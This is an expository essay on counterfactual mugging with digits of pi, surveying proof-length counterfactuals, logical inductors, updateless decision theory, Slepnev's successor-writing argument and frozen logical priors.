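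Agents also incur the penalty for being complicated, as in the last row of the table, and for people it is severe. A commenter in the later discussion pointed out that many math problems that people can't solve have shorter proofs than any reliable prediction of whether a person will pay. A proof about someone's choice would have to trace the workings of their brain, whereas a short program can compute 10,000 digits of pi in well under a second. So by proof length, even Nesov's original digit is too easy to stand in for a coin flip when the agent is a person.

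One reply was to measure proof length from what the agent already knows. Theorems that the agent has proved would count as axioms, so agents with different knowledge would get different counterfactuals. This removes the penalty for short proofs that nobody has found. But once an agent has calculated the digit, "the digit is odd" becomes an axiom, and refuting "the digit is even" takes a single line. The digit is then in the same position as 1+1=2, and the agent no longer has a reason to pay. Avoiding this requires fixing the list of theorems at some earlier moment, which again means choosing how much the agent is allowed to know.

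### When the shorter proof is the wrong one

Garrabrant proposed a general version of the rule as an informal conjecture. It says that if the shortest proof that A implies B is much shorter than any proof that A implies the opposite of B, then B is what would really follow if A were true. He did not define "much shorter" precisely, but used "half as long" as a placeholder. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which the rule gives the wrong answer.

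The agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 is worth 10 points if the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't, while action 2 is worth 5. The agent searches for a proof from those axioms that taking action 1 would bring it 10 points. If it finds one, it takes action 1, and otherwise action 2. It finds none and takes action 2. Since the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, it seems that action 1 would have brought it 10 points. Yet the axioms prove that action 1 would have brought it 0, by the following argument.

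1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then the axioms are consistent, because otherwise it would have got 0.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so there is a proof that action 1 brings 10.
3. The axioms are strong enough to confirm that this proof exists. They therefore prove that the agent takes action 1, that it gets 10, and hence that they are themselves consistent.
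4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, axioms of this kind that prove their own consistency are inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

No proof exists that action 1 would bring 10, so the rule selects 0. In a variant where the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length, both conclusions have proofs, and the proof of the wrong one is much shorter.

The counterexample post traces the error to step 2, where the reasoning runs backwards from the action to the conclusion that the search must have succeeded, although the search causes the action. Nesov's Omega avoids this by overwriting a result and following only what comes after it. An Omega that relies on proof length could make the same mistake if the shortest proof ran from the agent's payment back to some fact about how the agent decides.

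*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* repairs this case by adding the consistency of the axioms to the supposition. A proof that action 1 brings 10 then takes only a few lines, while a proof that it brings 0 requires proving Gödel's theorem. A note added at the top reports another counterexample, which refutes the revised conjecture. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (UDT is updateless decision theory) later listed how to define such what-ifs among the open problems for which its author knew of no definitive solution.

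*Counterfactual Induction* keeps proof length and builds it into a variant of the logical inductor, so that statements have definite prices even in an impossible world. Dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of A, as in ordinary conditional probability, is unreliable when A is false, because the inductor's price for A approaches zero and traders can then move the ratio at almost no cost.

The resulting values aren't probabilities. If exactly one of four outcomes must happen, the probabilities of the four statements of the form "one of these three happens" add up to 3. The rules in the post allow each of those statements a value of one half, which adds up to 2, so a trader could always profit against a market restricted to real probabilities. The post's author also had trouble showing that all the rules can hold together. In reply to a reader, the author accepted that the definition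 can't be applied to a supposition that is contradictory by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. It does cover "1 is even", because refuting that takes some arithmetic, but Omega couldn't use it to suppose that the digit is both even and not even.

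## A digit the agent can compute before it answers

Nesov uses the 10,000th digit of pi in place of a coin. Unlike the result of an unseen coin toss, this digit can be calculated, and the calculation is easy. An agent that does it can find out whether it is in the asking case before it answers Omega.

### What a digit of pi costs

According to numbertoolkit's *Benchmarks*, an Apple laptop calculated the first 10,000 digits of pi in 0.0008 seconds and the first million in 0.25 seconds. With mpmath, a slower library, the same laptop took 0.005 seconds and 9 seconds. GMP, a free library for arithmetic on very large numbers, takes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds for a million digits on ordinary processors and between 15 and 42 minutes for a billion, according to its developers.

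Yee's *y-cruncher* lists times and records for a program that mainly computes digits of pi. The record so far is 314 trillion digits, which the technology site StorageReview reached in November 2025 after running a 384-core server for 110 days. The run needed 2.1 petabytes of storage, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026).

| Digits calculated | Time | Machine |
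|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0008 seconds | Laptop (numbertoolkit) |
| 1 million | 0.25 seconds | Laptop (numbertoolkit) |
| 1 billion | about 14 seconds | Desktop (y-cruncher) |
| 314 trillion | 110 days | 384-core server (y-cruncher) |

Computing digits of π used to take much longer. The first computer calculation to reach 10,000 places in the University of St Andrews' *A chronology of π* is Genuys's, made on an IBM 704 in January 1958. It took 1.7 hours. The first calculation of a million digits, in 1973, took more than 23 hours. Nobody knew the 10,000th digit in 1956, so anyone hearing Nesov's offer then would have known no more about that digit than about an unseen coin toss.

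The millionth digit, which forum discussions often use as an example of a hard one, was already easy to compute when those discussions took place. *Million digits of pi*, a 2011 page from the SymPy mathematics software project, shows a calculation of that length taking 7.5 seconds. The result ends in 5, so if the leading 3 counts as the first digit, the millionth is odd and the agent is in the reward case. Omega would have to go past the 314 trillionth decimal place to find a digit that nobody has calculated.

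### Acting on one's own calculation

In 2009 Wei Dai argued that an agent should act on the digit it calculates. Suppose it can't work out the digit now but will be able to by the time Omega arrives. If the digit is odd, Omega predicts the agent's choice by simulating it. The simulated agent also calculates "odd" and pays, so Omega gives the real agent $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent calculates "even", refuses to pay and loses nothing.

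This is the policy of paying only if the digit is odd, which earns $50 more than always paying when Omega runs the program unchanged. The earlier self therefore wants the later self to act on the result of the calculation, and the agent faces none of the pressure to bind itself that makes the coin version awkward. The earlier self should be willing to spend up to $50 on the calculation, which a laptop does for almost nothing.

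Dai agreed that an updateless agent should keep its policy whatever Omega tells it about a coin, but thought that it could drop an outcome if its own calculation ruled it out. Nesov disagreed: "You don't 'update' on your own mathematical computations either." He argued that an agent can make plans for situations that turn out to be impossible, and that those plans can affect the situations that do occur. The agent therefore has to count the effects of a plan, he thought, even if it will never carry the plan out.

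Dai asked for an example and then set out the argument above. Nesov replied that when the digit is odd, Omega is asking what the agent would do if the calculation came out even, not what the agent will calculate. Dai's agent refuses in that case, so it gets nothing when the digit is odd. Nesov turned this reply into his post on the pi version, where Omega overwrites the result inside the agent's program.

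Dai is right about an Omega that runs the agent as it is, and Nesov is right about one that replaces the result. The offer specifies only that Omega pays an agent who "would have" handed over the money. The 2012 objection was that this phrase has no meaning for an agent that calculates the digit. If so, neither Dai nor Nesov can be right. The calculation takes under a thousandth of a second, so almost any agent with a computer would do it, and the objection covers the normal case.

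Another commenter in the 2012 discussion proposed Dai's plan in code, with one function that finds the digit's parity and another that pays if the first returns "odd". The commenter thought Omega could check each function separately and the agent would get its money. But the paying function doesn't pay when given "even", so the agent collects only if Omega runs the two together.

The agent could avoid this problem by not calculating the digit. An early proposal in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* is that an agent with the right decision theory should refuse to calculate certain things. It should pay Omega when the coin is a digit of pi, yet calculate that same digit when someone offers a *straight bet*, an ordinary wager on the digit. If a bookmaker lets the agent bet $100 at even money on either parity, guessing earns nothing on average and calculating earns $100 for certain.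 The agent has no reason to stay ignorant here, because the payoff doesn't depend on what it would have done had the parity been different.

If an agent calculates the digit for a bookmaker at noon, it still knows the digit when Omega arrives at one o'clock. Refusing to calculate no longer helps, and the agent has to disregard a fact it already knows.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* considers how long an agent should go on disregarding the digit it has computed. In its example, Omega comes back every week with the same offer about the same digit. An updateless agent that paid the first time pays every time, because repeating the offer multiplies the gains and losses by the same factor. This costs the agent $5,200 a year for the sake of a world in which pi has a different digit. The essay suggests, without fully endorsing the idea, that an agent might eventually update on any given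 fact and so stop paying. One objection is that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to change itself now so that it won't. The essay's answer is that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either.

A commenter on the same essay, posted on LessWrong as *In defense of open minded UDT*, points out another difference between a digit and a coin. An agent might have learned the digit after 1,000 days whether or not Omega ever came, and it would have refused a first offer made after that. Its answer then depends on whether the offer or the calculation came first.

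### An agent that already knows the distant digit

A 2018 forum post, mostly a write-up of a conversation, agrees with Dai but considers a much stronger agent. This agent gets its probabilities from a *universal inductor*, which is roughly a logical inductor that receives no theorems. It starts with no commitment to any particular mathematics and learns about a subject by conditioning, which means taking some statements as given and seeing what becomes probable.

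*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why a universal inductor can't stay uncertain about the digits of pi. The inductor gives more probability to sequences that short programs can print, and a short program prints all of pi. A sequence that matches pi for a trillion digits and then departs from it needs a longer program, which must also specify where the departure comes and what replaces the true digits. Once the inductor has seen enough of pi, it therefore gives nearly all its probability to the true continuation, even without the axioms of arithmetic.

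The 2018 post puts this inductor in a small version of the puzzle. Omega picks a distant binary digit. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided its policy is to pay when asked. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for $1. Since 1 is odd and 0 is even, these are the usual reward and asking cases. When the agent gives probability p to the digit being 1, a policy of paying is worth

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 dollars,

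which is positive when p is above one third.

An agent that knew nothing about the digit would set p to 0.5, expect 50 cents from a policy of paying, and adopt it. The inductor already has p close to 1 or 0. At p = 0.99, a policy of paying is worth $1.97, so the agent adopts it and collects $2 without being asked to pay. At p = 0.01, the same policy is worth −$0.97, so the agent refuses when Omega asks. Over many digits, half of them 1 and half 0, the agent using the inductor averages $1 per offer, twice what an agent that always pays would get.

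So the agent promises to pay if and only if it sees a digit that it knows is wrong. According to the author, this policy costs almost nothing, because the agent doesn't expect to have to pay. If it ever does see the wrong digit, it can conclude that it is inside Omega's counterfactual.

One reader objected that the puzzle is meant to use a question the agent can't solve in advance, and that a logical inductor can't predict a digit too distant to calculate efficiently. The second point is true of an inductor that has run for a limited time. But the post uses the probabilities that the inductor approaches as it runs forever, and in that limit no digit of pi is too distant. The result therefore has little bearing on an agent of today and a digit beyond place 314 trillion, though it is a reasonable model of an agent with a laptop and the 10,000th digit.

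### Two agents with the same knowledge

Nesov's reply to Dai seems to apply here too. To work out what the agent would do if the digit had been 0, Omega should also alter the agent's calculations, and then the agent wouldn't notice anything wrong.

According to the 2018 post, a universal inductor is very hard to alter in this way. Its probabilities come from the bets of a vast collection of traders, which includes every feasible method of calculation. Some traders calculate pi by well-known formulas and others by undiscovered ones. Some work on encrypted data, and some estimate digits from random samples. Others check their own work and return an error if anyone has tampered with it. Traders can even store digits of pi in the price of an obscure, rarely traded statement for another trader to read later. An Omega that lies about one digit must also lie about everything connected with it, and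 so on, until it is lying about all of mathematics.

This undermines Nesov's ranking of facts by how pervasive they are. His claim that a remote digit is easy to replace is plausible for a short program or a person, but in a universal inductor, a remote digit of pi is about as pervasive as the fact that 1 is odd. So how much of an agent Omega has to change depends on the agent as well as on the fact.

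Omega could instead find and overwrite only the most obvious calculations of the digit, then see what the altered agent does. The 2018 post compares two inductors under this procedure. Both are nearly certain, correctly, that the digit is 1.

- In inductor A, most of the influence belongs to traders whose calculations Omega can't recognise. After the alteration A still gives a high probability to 1. When Omega asks for $1 on the ground that the digit is 0, A takes this as a sign that it is in a what-if, and pays.
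- In inductor B, most of the influence belongs to traders whose calculations Omega can recognise and overwrite. After the alteration B gives a high probability to 0. When Omega asks, B takes itself to be in the asking case, and refuses.

Omega therefore rewards A and gives B nothing, although the two had the same beliefs about the digit and the same way of choosing. The author concludes that the problem is unfair, because Omega judges "the ritual of cognition" and not what the agent does. An agent can't be expected to act well through a version of itself whose beliefs someone else has changed. If a predictor simulated a copy of someone and made the copy believe the moon was about to hit the Earth, the original would have little control over what the copy did.

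The charge of unfairness is weaker than it looks. A third inductor that always pays, whatever probability it gives to the digit, collects the $2 whether its traders are hidden or exposed, because Omega's alteration doesn't affect its choice. Only agents whose payment depends on their estimate of the digit run the risk that B runs. The comparison of A and B shows that relying on one's own calculation is a gamble when Omega may have tampered with it, and Nesov would agree. But the comparison doesn't show that every policy gets unequal treatment.

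The author also considers an agent that knows both the digit and Omega's method of altering it. Its best move is to rewrite itself beforehand so that it pays exactly when its probabilities show signs of Omega's changes. This works only if Omega simulates the agent as it is after the rewriting. If Omega instead starts its reasoning from an earlier point, it may conclude that, had the digit been 0, the agent would have learned this before the game and rewritten itself to refuse. In that case the agent gets nothing. The author takes all this as evidence that these problems are about influencing what the predictor computes and have little to do with caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

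A second reader replied with a version in which Omega alters nothing. In the parities used here, it runs as follows.

1. At first, nobody can calculate anything about the parity of a certain digit, and that includes Omega. Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 later, supposing that the digit is even. Call this estimate e.
2. Later, everyone has enough time to calculate the digit.
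3. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability e.
4. If it is even, the agent may pay Omega $1.

An agent that reliably pays gets an e close to 1 and expects about 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. An agent that follows Dai's plan calculates the digit in step 2 and refuses to pay if it is even. Omega can foresee this without knowing the digit, so e is close to 0 and the agent gets almost nothing.

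This seems to me the best reply to both Dai and the 2012 objection. A forecaster who doesn't know the digit can make an ordinary forecast of whether the agent will pay if it checks the digit and finds it even. Omega doesn't have to reason from false mathematics if it makes this forecast early enough. For the 10,000th digit, the forecast would have had to be made before 1958, or by a forecaster who, like the agent, was initially unable to calculate the digit. Nesov's Omega already knows the digit when it makes its offer, so it can use this method only if it made its forecast before it looked.

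### Learning what the what-if leaves alone

Even in these games, it isn't always wise for the agent to stay ignorant. The 2018 post gives an example with two random bits. The auxiliary bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the main bit matches it 75% of the time. Omega plays the $2 and $1 game on the main bit, so 1 is the reward case and 0 is the asking case. The agent may look at the auxiliary bit before the game.

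An agent that always pays expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent that first looks at the auxiliary bit can do better. If the bit is 1, the main bit is probably 1 too, and a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If the bit is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so the agent refuses and gets $0. Each case happens half the time, so looking is worth $0.625 on average.

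The gain depends on what Omega does with the auxiliary bit. When the main bit is 1, Omega imagines that it was 0 and works out whether the agent would have paid. The gain is $0.625 if Omega keeps the auxiliary bit's actual value in this imagined case. Omega might instead set the auxiliary bit to 0 as well, or redraw it with a 3/4 chance of 0.

| Policy | What-if keeps the auxiliary bit | What-if always sets it to 0 | What-if draws it afresh |
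|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 | $0.125 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 | $0.375 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The policy that did best in the first column loses money in the second. Under that policy the agent pays when the auxiliary bit is 1 and the main bit is 0, but Omega always tests it on an auxiliary bit of 0, where it refuses, so it never earns the reward. The best policy in the second column is to pay only when the auxiliary bit is 0. An agent would never choose that policy after looking at the bit and updating on it, so it has to choose before it looks.

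The author generalises the first column by dividing what the agent might learn into X, everything that stays the same in Omega's what-if, and Y, everything that Omega may change. If the agent learns X before choosing a policy for responding to Y, it can choose the best policy for each value of X instead of using one policy for all of them. The average of the best results is never lower than the best average result, which is the standard proof that free information can't hurt. In the example, learning X first gives an average of $0.625 (from $1.25 and $0), while the best single policy gives $0.50.

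The resulting rule is to learn everything that Omega's hypothetical holds fixed, then choose a policy for the rest. The proof uses ordinary probability, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors.

For the digit of pi, the rule gives Dai's answer if Omega's counterfactual leaves the agent's calculation alone. The result then belongs to X, and the agent should calculate the digit and use it. The rule gives Nesov's answer if Omega overwrites the calculation. The result then belongs to Y, and the agent should choose a policy as though it didn't have the result.

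Most agents won't know which Omega they have met. Let r be the probability that Omega leaves the calculation alone. With Nesov's amounts, an agent that pays only if it calculates "odd" expects 0.5 × r × $10,000, or $5,000 × r. Always paying is worth $4,950, so the agent should act on its calculation only if r is above 99%. With the $2 and $1 of the 2018 post, acting on the calculation is worth r dollars and always paying is worth $0.50, so r only has to be above 50%.

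The division into X and Y is also less clear for mathematics than for random bits. Omega can change the main bit and keep the auxiliary bit without contradiction, but it can't change a digit of pi and keep a correct calculation of that digit. Whatever determines the digit has to change with it, so an agent that wants to learn everything else first must know which other facts Omega will change.

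## A program that must write its successor

An agent that has calculated a digit of pi can't unlearn it, but its programmer may have written it before anyone could calculate the digit. The programmer's ignorance is a possible reason for the agent to pay. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, built an argument on this in 2012. He listed its steps in a comment on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai's puzzle about two agents who could exchange control of a universe, and discussed it further in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. The steps are as follows, with odd as the reward case.

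1. A good way of deciding always does what it would have precommitted to doing.
2. Precommitment works like writing a successor. An AI that binds its later self is in the same position as an AI that writes the program which will act in its place.
3. Suppose an AI has to write a program P, which will face Omega's offer about the millionth digit of pi. The AI lacks the computing power to find the digit, but P will have as much as it needs. Whatever P wins or loses goes to the AI.
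4. Writing P comes down to supplying one bit: should P pay if asked?
5. Supplying that bit is the same as accepting or declining the bet "win $10,000 if the digit is odd, lose $100 if it is even".
6. An AI that can bet on digits of pi will accept. So P should pay, and by step 1 the AI itself should pay in the same situation, even once it can calculate the digit.

At even odds, the bet in step 5 has an expected value of $4,950. But the digit will be as obvious to P as 2+2=4. When Omega asks for the $100, P will pay despite having a proof that the digit is even. Slepnev found this startling because P seems to be accepting bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2+2=5. He acknowledged that the argument might show only that representing uncertainty about mathematics as probabilities is odd.

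Step 1 has no proof. When a reader of the 2012 post asked for one, another replied that agents in some universe could be punished for precommitting, so no strategy is best in every possible universe. But steps 3 to 5 don't depend on step 1. They determine what the AI should put in P, and the AI needs no theory of rationality to prefer $4,950 to nothing. Step 1 matters only for an agent that never had the chance to write its successor, or that is itself the successor and wants a reason to obey.

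### One bit or two

Nesov objected to step 4. The AI can't calculate the digit, but it can write P to calculate the digit first and then act on the result. P's instructions can refer to a result that P will calculate later, just as they can refer to an observation. If so, the AI doesn't have to decide now whether P pays, because P can decide later with better information.

A commenter called Tyrrell in the thread replied that being asked already reveals that the digit is even, because Omega asks only in that case. An instruction for being asked when the digit is odd would never apply, so the AI has one bit to set after all. Nesov agreed about the bit but thought it should be set to "refuse". Slepnev at first thought Nesov had refuted his argument, then added that he hadn't.

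I think Tyrrell's reply is right for some Omegas and wrong for others. Suppose that when the digit is odd, Omega runs P unaltered on the false message that it is even. P then receives the request while its own calculation gives "odd", so the AI has two bits to set: whether P pays after calculating "odd", and whether it pays after calculating "even". The best setting is Dai's plan of paying only after calculating "odd", which is worth $5,000. The AI has only one bit to set if Omega overwrites the calculation, because P then never receives a request alongside an odd result. The same is true if Omega makes its forecast before it knows the digit, by estimating what P will do on finding it even. Step 4 needs an Omega of one of these last two kinds.

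abramdemski uses self-modification to ask which what-if is the correct one, arguing informally that the right way to reason from a mathematical falsehood is the one an agent would give itself if it lacked it. That might settle how the agent should reason, but it doesn't oblige Omega to reason the same way.

### What being asked reveals

Tyrrell's reply led Nesov to another problem. If being asked reveals the digit, it also reveals that the policy of paying, worth $4,950 beforehand, is now worth −$100.

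The coin version has the same two numbers, but there an updateless agent has a reason to keep using the first. It calculates over a fixed collection of possible worlds, some with heads and some with tails, and learns from Omega's request only which of them it is in, so the heads worlds still count. A commenter on the 2012 post explains how mathematics differs by comparing boxes with calculators. If you open a box and find it empty, it may still be full in other possible worlds, but if you work out a sum, you learn what every working calculator displays in all possible worlds. An agent that learns the digit is even therefore learns that the collection never contained a world where it was odd.

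The commenter's agent can foresee at the start how it will value the policy after each possible result. The commenter doesn't know how the agent should balance these points of view, but for this puzzle the answer seemed to be "don't pay up".

The AI in step 3 can do the balancing easily, though. It knows that P will value the policy of paying at either −$100 or $10,000 and has no idea which, so it averages them and gets $4,950 again. P's better information doesn't help the AI, because P can use it only to refuse, and a P that would refuse never earns the $10,000. So the argument holds as advice about what to write, but it is weaker as advice to P, which already knows that paying will cost $100. Another commenter made a similar distinction, saying that starting probabilities that never change are very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but that Dai was asking "what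 decision theory should I be following?", which seems much harder.

Nesov also questioned whether an agent should copy an earlier commitment at all. In his view, the agent in the asking case and the agent in the reward case need to agree on a policy by setting aside only the knowledge they don't share. They would ignore the result of a coin toss, which they don't share, but both may use a digit of pi, because anyone can calculate it. The agent then keeps its money. This works if the agent in the reward case also calculates "even". If mathematics is different there, as the offer seems to require, that agent calculates "odd" and the digit isn't shared. Nesov changed his mind more than once in the thread and finally said he was confused.

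### Freezing the ignorance

Slepnev concluded that the AI's initial uncertainty about mathematics should be "frozen" into what it wants. Its designer would give it a logical prior recording how much the designer cares about each way mathematics might turn out, just as an updateless agent's ordinary prior records how much its designer cares about each possible physical world. Slepnev called this a very tall order.

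One reader thought the proposal was a type error. An agent should care about the things mathematical statements describe, so a sensible prior would cover mathematical structures and not sentences about them. This may be the right way to refine the idea, but it makes the mugging harder to state, since there is presumably no structure in which arithmetic is the same and the millionth digit of pi is different.

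Benson-Tilsen explains in *Open problem* why an agent without a frozen prior is unstable. An agent that doesn't know whether a digit is odd or even has to give some weight to worlds of each kind and make trade-offs between them. Once it learns that the digit is even, it may stop caring about the odd worlds. The weights are part of the agent's goals, so learning a theorem changes those goals. The earlier agent therefore has the same reason to restrain its later self as it would have to restrain another agent with different goals.

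The open problem is to find what Benson-Tilsen calls a thin prior. It must contain a fixed set of mathematical facts and gain no more as the agent refines it, yet those facts must be enough to predict the consequences of different policies. The agent must also be able to use the results of later computations. A logical inductor fails the first requirement. Early on, its price for a claim about the 10^100th binary digit of pi will be near 50 cents at best. After about 10^100 steps, the price will be near $1 or $0 because traders have computed the digit. Nor does the inductor provide a good way to find what it would have believed had the calculation gone the other way.

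Setting one bit also makes the AI's task look simpler than it usually is. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) describes the general difficulty. An agent that will only make observations can write a complete list at the start of what to do after each one, and its later selves can follow it. If they will also learn mathematics, the starting agent can't write such a list, because it can't hold all the calculations they might do. It has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't understand. Slepnev's AI understands "pay if asked", but it would need a similar instruction for every offer about every digit, including offers it hasn't thought of.

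### The weak agent, the strong agent and the bookmaker

Slepnev took the problem to the 2013 workshop and summarised the results in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which credits most of the ideas to him and Paul Christiano. The notes begin with a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit and should agree to pay, and a "smart" agent, which finds the digit as obvious as 1=1 and should refuse.

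Each verdict looks right on its own, but the two agents can't be stages of one well-designed agent, because the stupid agent would write a successor that pays. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) says bluntly that dumb agents don't want to become smart agents. Being updateless about observations doesn't remove the conflict, because a smart agent of that kind still considers only worlds consistent with the mathematics it knows, and the digit is even in all of them.

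A crude way to restore agreement is to keep the smart agent ignorant of the digit, but then it would also have to guess when a bookmaker offered it a straight bet. Slepnev wanted a single agent that pays Omega but calculates the digit when a bookmaker offers a bet. It shouldn't need to be told which kind of offer it has received, since real offers aren't labeled.

### Random proofs in false theories

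The workshop's first idea for a logical prior was to build random theories one axiom at a time. The process starts with no axioms and goes through every possible statement. It skips a statement that the theory so far already settles, and otherwise adds the statement or its negation at random. Fallenstein and Christiano had earlier designed this method for consistent theories. A logical prior also has to include theories with an undiscovered contradiction, such as one containing a false claim about a remote digit, so the workshop required only that a theory have no short proof of a contradiction.

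The process can then get stuck, because a theory with no short contradiction may gain one whether the process adds a certain statement or its negation. Going back to adjust the earlier probabilities might make them oscillate forever. A second attempt scored theories by how many consistency checks they pass, but it failed because it let the same supposition imply both a statement and its negation.

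The version described as successful in the notes is still based on proofs. It uses a list of theories, each with a weight, and a program that describes the agent's situation and returns a payoff. For an offer about the billionth digit, one theory could be Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and another could be the same axioms plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these theories is inconsistent, but proving it requires calculating the digit. The agent uses the following method to estimate what would happen if it ran some program B.

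1. Pick a theory at random according to the weights.
2. Generate a random proof in that theory, with probability depending on its length, and throw it away if it is invalid.
3. Keep it only if it proves a statement of the form "if the agent runs B, the payoff is u".
4. Repeat. The probability of payoff u, given B, is the share of the kept proofs that end in u.

For any program B, these probabilities add up to 1, even if the agent won't run B. In a false theory every payoff is provable, but if shorter proofs are more likely to be drawn, a random proof will almost never contain the whole calculation of a distant digit of pi. The method therefore relies on proof length, like the test that trusts the shorter proof. A finite sample of proofs is enough for any desired precision, so a real program could in principle use this method.

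The agent looks for the program with the highest expected payoff, then runs it and returns its result. It doesn't use any message it has received, such as Omega's request, to choose the program, but passes the message to the program it has chosen. Slepnev took the idea of choosing a program instead of an act from Dai's UDT2, which Dai had proposed in 2011 and later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Dai had a different problem in mind, in which an agent with a huge amount of computing time accidentally simulates a slower opponent and then exploits it. UDT2 also chooses how long to think before switching to the new program, and Dai wasn't very happy with it. Slepnev named his version UDT1.5 to avoid using a whole version number on something that might turn out to be wrong.

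### Both offers worked through

We give the "even" theory and the "odd" theory a weight of one half each, and assume that relevant proofs turn up equally often in both. In the odd case, Omega overwrites the result of any calculation with "even". The bookmaker pays $110 if the digit is odd and takes $100 if it is even.

| Offer | Program the agent could run | Payoff in the "even" theory | Payoff in the "odd" theory | Average |
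|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Mugging | Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Mugging | Calculate, pay only if odd | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Straight bet | Bet on odd without calculating | −$100 | +$110 | +$5 |
| Straight bet | Don't bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Straight bet | Calculate, bet only if odd | $0 | +$110 | +$55 |

A proof about a program that calculates the digit doesn't have to include the calculation. It can show that the program's procedure gives the right parity, whatever that is, and then take the parity from the theory's extra axiom. So the agent can see, before it knows the digit, that calculating is worth $55 with the bookmaker and nothing with this Omega.

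With the bookmaker, the agent runs the program that calculates the digit and bets or doesn't depending on the result, so it never loses. If it could choose only acts, the bookmaker's offer would be a choice between $5 and nothing. With Omega, the agent runs the program that pays when asked. A much faster agent with the same theories and weights would choose the same program, because calculating the digit doesn't change the weights. The stupid agent therefore no longer wants a different successor from the one it will get.

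If Omega runs the agent unaltered, the third row of the table changes to $0 and $10,000, an average of $5,000, and the agent chooses Dai's plan. The construction therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Dai and Nesov, because the way the programmer describes Omega already determines which plan the agent chooses.

Slepnev claims that the algorithm handles both offers "given a suitable prior", and the prior in the table was chosen by hand to meet that condition. The notes don't specify which theories to include or how to weigh them. The effect of the weights is also less simple than the table suggests, because the method pools the proofs from all the theories before calculating probabilities. Suppose the proof that paying leads to $10,000 is somewhat longer than the proof that it leads to −$100, since it has to follow Omega's counterfactual. If random sampling finds the longer proof 200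 times less often, the average payoff becomes (10,000 − 200 × 100)/201, or about −$50, and the agent refuses. Averaging within each theory first and then across theories would avoid this, but the notes define the probabilities over the pooled proofs.

A theory that includes an obvious falsehood such as 1+1=3 probably does less harm. It has short proofs that any program gets any payoff, so it should support paying and refusing about equally. The notes also leave open whether an agent should weigh theories separately from possible universes or treat both as one kind of uncertainty.

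*Naturalistic Logical Updates* replaces the 2013 prior with one that draws sentences at random and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. The first attempt at the workshop worked in much the same way, but the new prior checks for contradictions using a logic that covers only "and", "or", "not" and claims about what arithmetic can prove. A program can always complete this check. The process also never gets stuck, because a statement and its negation can't both contradict the accepted sentences unless those already contradict each other.

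This prior is meant to let an agent treat a theorem the same way whether its own theorem prover or somebody else's computer proved it. The post also suggests that frozen weights could give sensible behaviour in ordinary life, because in a world that nobody is likely to be simulating, the best policy under the frozen prior should be very close to what an updating agent would do. But the post did not show that the probabilities become coherent as the agent proves more theorems, and it offered the property as suggestive of a well-behaved decision theory, not as a proof of one.

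### What the designer couldn't work out

If an agent should keep its first state of ignorance, someone has to identify that state. A commenter under Dai's puzzle suggested using the earliest moment when anyone could make a general commitment on the agent's behalf. That seems to be when the programmer writes the agent. The programmer knows the first digit of pi but not the millionth, so the agent may treat only the millionth as uncertain.

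A fact is therefore hard enough to stand in for a coin if the agent's designer could not have worked it out, however obvious it is to the agent. An agent may find a digit of pi as obvious as 2+2=4 and still pay, but 2+2=4 itself fails this test because every designer knows it. Benson-Tilsen reaches the same conclusion by considering which facts an agent can safely start with. A thin prior can include some mathematical facts from the outset without harm, and nobody will be able to mug the agent with them. Only facts that the agent learns later cause instability.

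The test handles 1+1=2 without relying on long odds or short proofs, but it can give different answers to agents with identical knowledge. A program written in 1956, when nobody knew the 10,000th digit of pi, should pay Nesov's Omega, while a program written today should refuse, even if both know the same things by the time Omega arrives. A commenter on the 2012 post disliked tying an agent's concerns to one arbitrary moment, and suspected that two updateless agents might fail to cooperate only because their designers had fixed their priors at different times.

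"Out of reach" is also vague for a designer who could calculate the digit but hasn't. Suppose she calculates it, then writes a paying program if the digit is odd and a refusing one if it is even. If Omega's counterfactual starts after she has finished, she collects $10,000 in the odd case and loses nothing in the even case. If it includes her calculation, Omega concludes that she would have written the refusing program had the digit been even, and she gets nothing either way. A designer who knows how far back Omega looks can decide whether to calculate. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the 2018 post on universal inductors, similarly weakens the case for freezing everything, on the grounds that an agent gains by learning whatever the counterfactual doesn't change.

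The test also needs a designer. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski asks which properties of an AI system will survive once it can modify itself, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Someone always wrote the first version of such a system, and that person's ignorance can serve as the starting point. A person who meets Omega has no designer. She could start from what she knew as a child, but then she would have to pay even when Omega uses the first digit of pi.

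## Two agents who could exchange control of a universe

Slepnev's argument about writing a successor began as a comment on a different puzzle. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, which Dai posted in March 2012, a digit of pi determines which of two agents controls a universe, and that agent can then give control away. The agents are a paperclip maximiser, which wants only as many paperclips as possible, and a staples maximiser, which wants only staples.

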